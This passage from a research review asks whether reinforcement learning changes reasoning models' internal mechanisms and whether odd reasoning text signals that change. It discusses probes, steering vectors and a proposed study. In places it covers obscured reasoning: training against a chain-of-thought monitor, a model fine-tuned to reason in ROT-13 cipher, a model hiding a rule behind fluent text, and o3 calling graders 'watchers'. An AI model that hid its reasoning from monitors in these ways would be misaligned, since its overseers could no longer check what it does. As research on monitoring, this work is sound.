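The other qualification concerns the "when" in the paper's title. The trained model decides where to steer and which vector to use, and Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches this timing. But a network needs some internal process to recognize that a calculation looks doubtful and should be checked now. If training created or substantially changed that process, it changed a mechanism, even if the checking itself works as it did in the base model.

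Ward and colleagues (2025) found directions in base models that can steer reasoning, and argue that training repurposes existing representations. If a direction survives training but takes on a different role, a probe that relies on it could give results as misleading as if the direction had moved.

### Probing thirteen checkpoints

Comparing only the start and end of training can miss changes along the way. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints, from step 200 to 2,600, on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They took problems the model had solved, planted a mistake in an early step (such as adding 3 to one of the numbers), and let the model continue. They then trained probes to detect the mistake from the model's activations.

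They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trace with a mistake than to one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the added 3, AUROC ranged from 0.798 to 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints, a difference smaller than the statistical uncertainty. It was similarly steady for two other kinds of mistake. In a wider check of 17 layers at five checkpoints, only layer 13 varied by clearly more than the uncertainty, and it showed no consistent trend.

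A steady score shows that the information about mistakes stayed available, but if each checkpoint had its own probe, that information could have moved to a different direction. Bangera and Gupta partly address this with a second test, in which they trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones using activations from traces without mistakes. At tokens in the middle of the reasoning, the probes did little better than chance, which makes a large change there unlikely. At the final answer token, they reached 0.93, so training had changed something about how the model produces its answer.

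They conclude that reinforcement learning changed the model's output but not its internal representation of arithmetic mistakes. They also expect error probes trained on an early version of the model to work on later ones. To test this directly, one could fit a probe at step 200 and apply it unchanged at step 2,600.

The result supports only narrow conclusions, mainly because the model barely improved. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there may have been little internal change to find. Bangera and Gupta also took no measurements before step 200, so they could have missed a rapid early change like the one Yue and colleagues' model showed in its first 150 steps. In some layers the probes already scored above 0.97, which left almost no room for the signal to become clearer. As Bangera and Gupta acknowledge, a probe can also find information that the model never uses.

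### Problems the base model never solves

If reinforcement learning only selects among things a base model can already do, the trained model should never solve a problem that the base model cannot. There are apparent exceptions. Of about 50 programming problems that Yue and colleagues list, the trained model solved 20, including one, problem 430, that the base model did not solve. A program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. NVIDIA's ProRL team also reports tasks that the trained model solved and the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Bangera and Gupta found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training, but the test had 128 problems, so the increase is only three problems.

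No finite number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. After 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). An exception such as problem 430 might therefore be a problem that the model solves too rarely for the sampling to catch. But a rare success is weak evidence that the base model has the ability in a useful sense.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts, so pass@k will count the problem as within its reach if k is large enough. To solve it nine times in ten, a trained model needs to get each step right about 99% of the time. By the log(1/p) argument, its outputs need to move only about 7 nats, but it may still need new computation to choose steps that reliably. Pass@k can't distinguish a model that has learned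 new computation from one that uses its old methods more often.

The exceptions are more common when training is longer and more varied. Yue and colleagues mostly trained their own models on one kind of task for a few hundred steps, and they leave open whether models from much larger runs would outperform the base model. They suspect that current methods struggle to discover new reasoning because almost any output far from what the base model usually produces is nonsense and earns no reward. If so, better exploration or training with feedback over many turns could change the result.

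### How much reinforcement learning the measured models had

Most of the evidence comes from fairly short training of small models:

| Study | Measurement | Model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Outputs | Qwen2.5-7B | 450 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Outputs | Qwen3-4B | 460 steps |
| Bangera and Gupta | Activations | OLMo-2-1B | 2,600 steps |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 1.5B distilled model | Over 3,000 steps |
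| Mukherjee and colleagues | Weights | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Over 8,000 steps |

Training steps aren't directly comparable because the number of traces per step varies. Yue and colleagues' 450 steps used about 461,000 traces, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. R1-Zero is by far the most heavily trained of the five models, but the only measurement available for it is a count of changed weights, which reveals the least about mechanism.

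Even R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only about 4% as many GPU-hours as its base model's pretraining (about 101,000 against 2.66 million), according to DeepSeek-AI. The share has since grown. DeepSeek reports that its budget for all training after pretraining exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost for DeepSeek-V3.2, and xAI said in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at pretraining scale. Developers seldom publish such figures, so the share for most leading models in 2026 is uncertain. Some have probably had far more reinforcement learning than any model whose activations outsiders have compared with its base model's.

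Pretrained mechanisms may not persist equally well in those models. The longest runs changed the most weights, and steering recovered less of the gap on hard mathematics problems in the larger Open-Reasoner-Zero models. However, the principal directions stayed stable even in a long run, and nobody has shown that a pretrained circuit disappeared or was replaced during outcome-based reinforcement learning.

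R1-Zero would be a good model to test next, because its weights and its base model's weights are public and its traces mix languages. Researchers could apply Venhoff and colleagues' steering method to the two models. If vectors from the base model recovered most of R1-Zero's gain, the strange text would have appeared while most of the pretrained abilities remained usable. A low recovery would be harder to interpret, since the method may work less well on such a large model, but it would be the first sign that text drift and a deeper change had occurred together.

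## Testing text drift as an early indicator of internal change

To be a useful indicator, text drift should appear in most training runs that change a model's mechanisms and in few that don't. It should also appear early. If training breaks a probe at step 1,000 and the reasoning text doesn't drift until step 3,000, people will have relied on wrong probe readings for 2,000 steps.

Testing whether text drift is an early indicator of internal change requires measuring both in the same model. Few studies do this, and the most detailed one is about language mixing.

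### Scripts in the text and in the hidden layers

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested R1, its distilled versions and several other reasoning models in 15 languages. The models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and mixed them more on harder questions. Their final answers mostly stayed in the question's language.

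The team used the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activity into token probabilities and applies it to an intermediate layer. This gives a rough estimate of the token the network would produce if it stopped there. Three distilled models solved puzzles about liars and truth-tellers in Arabic and Hindi, and the team recorded the script of the top token at each layer.

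When the 70-billion-parameter model worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated its hidden layers, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the final ones. As the puzzles grew from two characters to eight, Latin script became more common in both the hidden layers and the traces. Across difficulty levels, the correlation between script use in the layers and in the traces ranged from 0.72 to 0.996, depending on the model and the script.

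These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on seven points, one per difficulty level, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate. The model also usually writes the last layer's top token, so the late layers match the text almost by definition.

The comparison is also between easy and hard puzzles given to the same finished network, so its text and activity changed without any change in its weights. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore have to use the same questions throughout, because harder questions could produce language mixing that looks like an effect of training.

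### Forcing the reasoning into one script

Wang and colleagues also blocked every token outside a chosen script during the reasoning, while leaving the final answer unrestricted. Averaged over the three distilled models, accuracy on the puzzles was:

| Language of the question | No restriction | Latin script only | Chinese script only | Question's own script only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 35% | 59% | 39% | 5% |
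| Arabic | 31% | 45% | 41% | 29% |
| Japanese | 32% | 53% | 31% | 33% |
| Chinese | 66% | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 57% | 82% |

The largest gain was in Hindi, where the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 33% to 71% when it could use only Latin script. Without the restriction, about a quarter of its Hindi attempts never reached an answer and counted as wrong. If those had been right as often as the rest, accuracy would have been only about 45%, so most of the gain must have another cause. The model seems to reason better in Latin script, presumably in English, and to switch to it too rarely.

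In Chinese, keeping the reasoning in Chinese script lowered performance by one percentage point, a smaller drop than Li and colleagues found with a similar restriction on QwQ-32B-Preview. Reliance on language mixing apparently varies by model and task.

### A new mechanism or an old one?

Language mixing could come from a mechanism that training created or from one that the base model already had. The Hindi results fit the second explanation better. Pretraining data contains far more English than Hindi, and earlier research found that Llama models rely on English internally even when they work in other languages.

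The models that DeepSeek-AI started from already mixed languages, and distillation made the mixing more common. Wang and colleagues scored mixing by the entropy of the languages in a trace, which is zero for a trace in one language. After distillation, the average score rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 0.17 to 0.26 for the 32-billion-parameter one, and from 0.07 to 0.23 for the Llama model.

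DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model of R1-Zero, may have mixed languages more than R1-Zero did. Li and colleagues found that the base model switched languages on 32.2% of Chinese problems, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero. They discount this figure because the base model often rambled about unrelated things instead of stopping. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a base model's text is clean.

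Running the same mixed traces through a distilled model and the model it started from, then comparing the logit-lens results, could settle the question. If the hidden layers use English to the same extent in both, the mechanism predates the distillation. Neither team made this comparison. The three models in the internal analysis also had no outcome-based reinforcement learning of their own, and R1-Zero was too expensive for that team to include.

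### Following text and internals through training

As of October 2026, no published study appears to track both the legibility of reasoning traces and a model's mechanisms across reinforcement-learning checkpoints. Li and colleagues counted language switches at the Tina checkpoints but did not examine activations there. Bangera and Gupta probed activations at 13 checkpoints but did not measure readability.

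The closest work is *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Tang and colleagues (2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO for 600 steps and collected its activations at the start and every 50 steps. They then trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, so that each feature stood for the same direction throughout. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint would have produced features in a different order each time, with no simple way to match them.

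Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in the late layers. The features that grew stronger respond mostly to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. The share of outputs with the required answer tag rose from 9% to 53%, while the share with a correct answer in any format rose only from 28% to 31%. When the team added the strengthened directions to the starting model's activations, 60% of its outputs had the tag, so a small internal change was enough to produce a conspicuous change in the text.

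About 86% of the strengthening took place in the first 50 steps, before reasoning improved. Most of the change was over by the first saved checkpoint, so the data can't show whether the text or the features changed first.

In another run, the change in text would have been a false alarm. The average output on training questions shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model had learned to write only the answer tag. On new problems, however, the same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length, and a set of features the model needs for arithmetic remained stable.

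These arithmetic features also provide some evidence of internal change that a reader would miss, because the trained model's solutions still look like ordinary working. The features stayed active as the trained model wrote its solutions but faded in the starting model. Disabling them in the trained model reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 24%. Forcing them on in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. Training may have changed how the network keeps these features active.

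The method has large gaps. The autoencoder leaves about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the main measurements come from the last token of the question, before the model has written any reasoning. Du and colleagues also didn't score legibility. They found that reinforcement learning weakened features for broken characters, stray East Asian text and leaked code in a model with less prior fine-tuning, so training may have made that model's text cleaner.

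### Sorting the known cases

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to write unreadable text. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes fine-tuning a distilled 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "the answer" becomes "gur nafjre". The logit lens can recover English translations of the coded words from the model's layers. Training must have added or strengthened a way to encode the words, since none of the open models tested could reason coherently in the cipher from a prompt alone. But the English words inside the network suggest that much of the underlying reasoning survived.

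The known cases fall into four groups:

| | Mechanisms changed | Mechanisms largely unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Text changed** | o3 came to use "watchers" for graders (inferred, with no internal measurements) | Du and colleagues' model wrote bare answer tags while its arithmetic features stayed stable; small models wrote nonsense after high-temperature training (inferred) |
| **Text stayed readable** | A loan model learned a hidden rule while writing fluent English (inferred from its answers); distilled models gained abilities that steering could not reproduce in their base models (inferred, and the method may be at fault) | Probes for arithmetic mistakes worked equally well at 13 OLMo-2 checkpoints (readability inferred) |

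The upper left cell, the combination that an indicator is supposed to detect, contains no confirmed case, possibly because nobody has measured the internals of the models with the strangest text. The number of cases in each cell does not show how common each combination is, because researchers tend to write about striking examples.

### How much should odd text change an estimate?

Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that reinforcement learning has substantially changed a model's mechanisms, and then we see odd text in its traces. How much we should change our estimate depends on how often odd text appears in models with such changes and how often it appears in models without them. Nobody knows these rates, so all the numbers in this example are invented.

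Say that odd text appears in 60% of changed models and 40% of unchanged ones. The rate for unchanged models is high because a hosting fault, a high sampling temperature or later fine-tuning can also produce odd text. Out of 1,000 models, 300 have changed and 180 of those write odd text. Of the 700 unchanged models, 280 do too. The chance that a model with odd text has changed is

180 / (180 + 280) = 39%

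Among models with readable text, 120 have changed and 420 have not, so the chance that one of them has changed is 120/540, or 22%. Moving from 30% to 39% or 22% would rarely change a decision about whether to repeat an expensive analysis.

A narrower sign could be more informative. Suppose we count only shifts in a word's meaning that began before any later fine-tuning and persist when we run the model on a second host. If such shifts appear in 40% of 300 changed models and 10% of 700 unchanged ones, 120 changed and 70 unchanged models have them. The chance that a model with such a shift has changed is then 120/190, or 63%.

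The narrower sign would be missing from 180 changed models and 630 unchanged ones, so 22% of the models without it would have changed. That is the same share as among models with readable text, so not finding the sign is no more reassuring. The stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses 60% of the changed models. It also takes much more work, judging by the manual review needed to notice "watchers" in o3.

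Two odd words in the same model's reasoning text shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence. If a single accident of sampling made both "illusions" and "marinade" common, finding the second word adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

### Why training for readability would spoil the indicator

Developers can make traces readable by rewarding readability, but then the wording partly reflects the reward. Suppose that, in the example, a readability reward removes odd text from nine-tenths of the models that had it in each group, without affecting their mechanisms. Odd text now appears in 6% of changed models and 4% of unchanged ones. Of the models with readable text, 282 have changed and 672 have not, so the chance of a change is 29.6%. This is close to the 30% for all models, so readable text is almost no evidence either way.

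Odd text would still raise the estimate to 39%, but only 46 of the 1,000 models would write any. The loss could be worse in practice, because a reward might remove meaningful odd words more effectively than meaningless ones. A judge can penalize a sentence for making no sense but may ignore a stray symbol.

Rewards that depend on the trace are already in use. DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1 for consistent language, and some of Claude's traces reportedly reached its graders by accident. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes training models using GRPO, with a reward that comes partly from a monitor that reads the reasoning. Three other monitors are used for evaluation, which helps to show whether the models have learned only to score well with the training monitor. Using separate monitors would not restore the lost evidence about mechanisms, because training has still shaped the text.

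Rewarding readability can still be worthwhile, since a person checking a model's reasoning may benefit more from readable traces than from a weak warning sign. A developer could get some of both benefits by training a second copy of the model without the readability reward and monitoring its text, although the two copies' internal mechanisms might develop differently.

### Other indicators

Three other measurements could give a warning, and each requires more access than reading the text:

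| Indicator | What it requires | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of odd text | Traces from two checkpoints | Very low | Unknown |
| Probability of the traces under the base model | Traces and the base model's token probabilities | Low | Short for changes in output, unknown for mechanisms |
| Probes across checkpoints | Activations at each checkpoint and labeled examples | Moderate, with one probe per feature | Can detect a change by the next checkpoint |
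| Steering-vector recovery | Weights and activations of both models | High | Untested, since researchers have used it only on finished models |

Running the base model over the trained model's traces measures their probability under the base model. For 1,000 traces of 4,000 tokens each and a 32-billion-parameter base model, this takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, close to the 2.0 × 10¹⁷ that Bangera and Gupta used for their whole study of a one-billion-parameter model. The measurement can catch readable changes that a count of odd words would miss, but it still measures only outputs, not mechanisms. It works best with a list of the least probable tokens, since averages can hide them.

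The best test with probes is to fit one to the base model, apply it unchanged to later checkpoints, and also fit a new one to each checkpoint. If the old probe fails and the new one works, the network still represents the information, but differently. If both fail, the network may no longer represent it in a form that this type of probe can detect.

Text drift can interfere with this test, because a probe may fail on strange wording even if the direction it measures hasn't changed. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, probes could detect the decision at similar depths in the starting model and in two versions trained with reinforcement learning. But a probe fitted in one evaluation setting did not work reliably in another. Using exactly the same text for every checkpoint avoids confusing a change in wording with a change in the direction. Even then, a probe for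 arithmetic mistakes will not detect changes in how the network represents graders.

Steering-vector recovery covers more of the model at once, but it takes the most work. Venhoff and colleagues tried autoencoders at six layers and ten sizes for each model, then trained three sets of vectors and kept the best. The categories were fairly robust, as an average of 93% of features matched when the team retrained one autoencoder five times.

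A low recovery score can come from poor steering as well as from a real change in the model's mechanisms. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning recovered 28% of the gap even when it was steered at random positions, so QwQ's average of about 20% might not mean that it had learned new mechanisms. The categories are also biased towards mathematics, so the method could miss a change in how a model reasons about people or oversight.

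### A study that could settle the question

The missing experiment would measure text and mechanisms at the same checkpoints, in enough training runs to estimate how often the two change together. It could work like this:

1. Take a small base model with public weights and train many copies with outcome-based reinforcement learning. Use no KL penalty, length penalty or readability reward in the main group. Vary the random seed and include both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.
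2. Add comparison groups. High-temperature runs should produce odd text with little internal change. In another group, penalize activity along a direction that a probe reads, so that the network has to carry the information elsewhere. This would test whether the internal measurements can detect a known change.
3. Save checkpoints every few steps at first, and less often later.
4. At each checkpoint, generate traces for a fixed set of questions with the same software and temperature. Count foreign words and rare words separately, measure the traces' probability under the base model, and check whether words have changed their meanings.
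5. Feed all checkpoints the same text and apply the probes fitted to the base model. Disable features that the base model needs for the task and see whether the trained model still needs them.

For word meanings, the researchers could measure how often the model writes "watchers" rather than "grader" when it refers to a grader, a comparison that is missing for o3. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes another useful measurement, which estimates at each step whether a network's answer is already fixed before its trace reaches that answer. Because this measurement tests faithfulness, it could show a growing gap between the text and the computation even if the text remains readable.

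The researchers should decide in advance what counts as a changed mechanism. They could reasonably count a mechanism as changed if a probe trained on the base model fails after reinforcement learning while a newly fitted one works, or if disabling a feature no longer lowers accuracy as it did in the base model. They should count only differences larger than those between repeated analyses of the base model.

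The number of runs matters more than the number of checkpoints. Text and mechanisms may both change gradually during training, so they could look closely related within a single run even if neither predicts the other. With the invented rates of 60% and 40%, the study would need about 97 changed runs and 97 unchanged ones for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. With rates of 40% and 10%, it would need about 32 of each. Either number of runs is feasible only with small models, and the result might not carry over to a model like o3.

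A cheap pilot study could use the Tina checkpoints, where language mixing eventually spread to every response. If probes trained on the base model kept working throughout, this would be at least one case where the text changed greatly without a detectable change in the features the probes read. If the probes failed, it would matter whether the text drifted first. Text drift would be useful as an early indicator only if it predicted internal changes at later checkpoints better than the number of training steps and the model's accuracy do.
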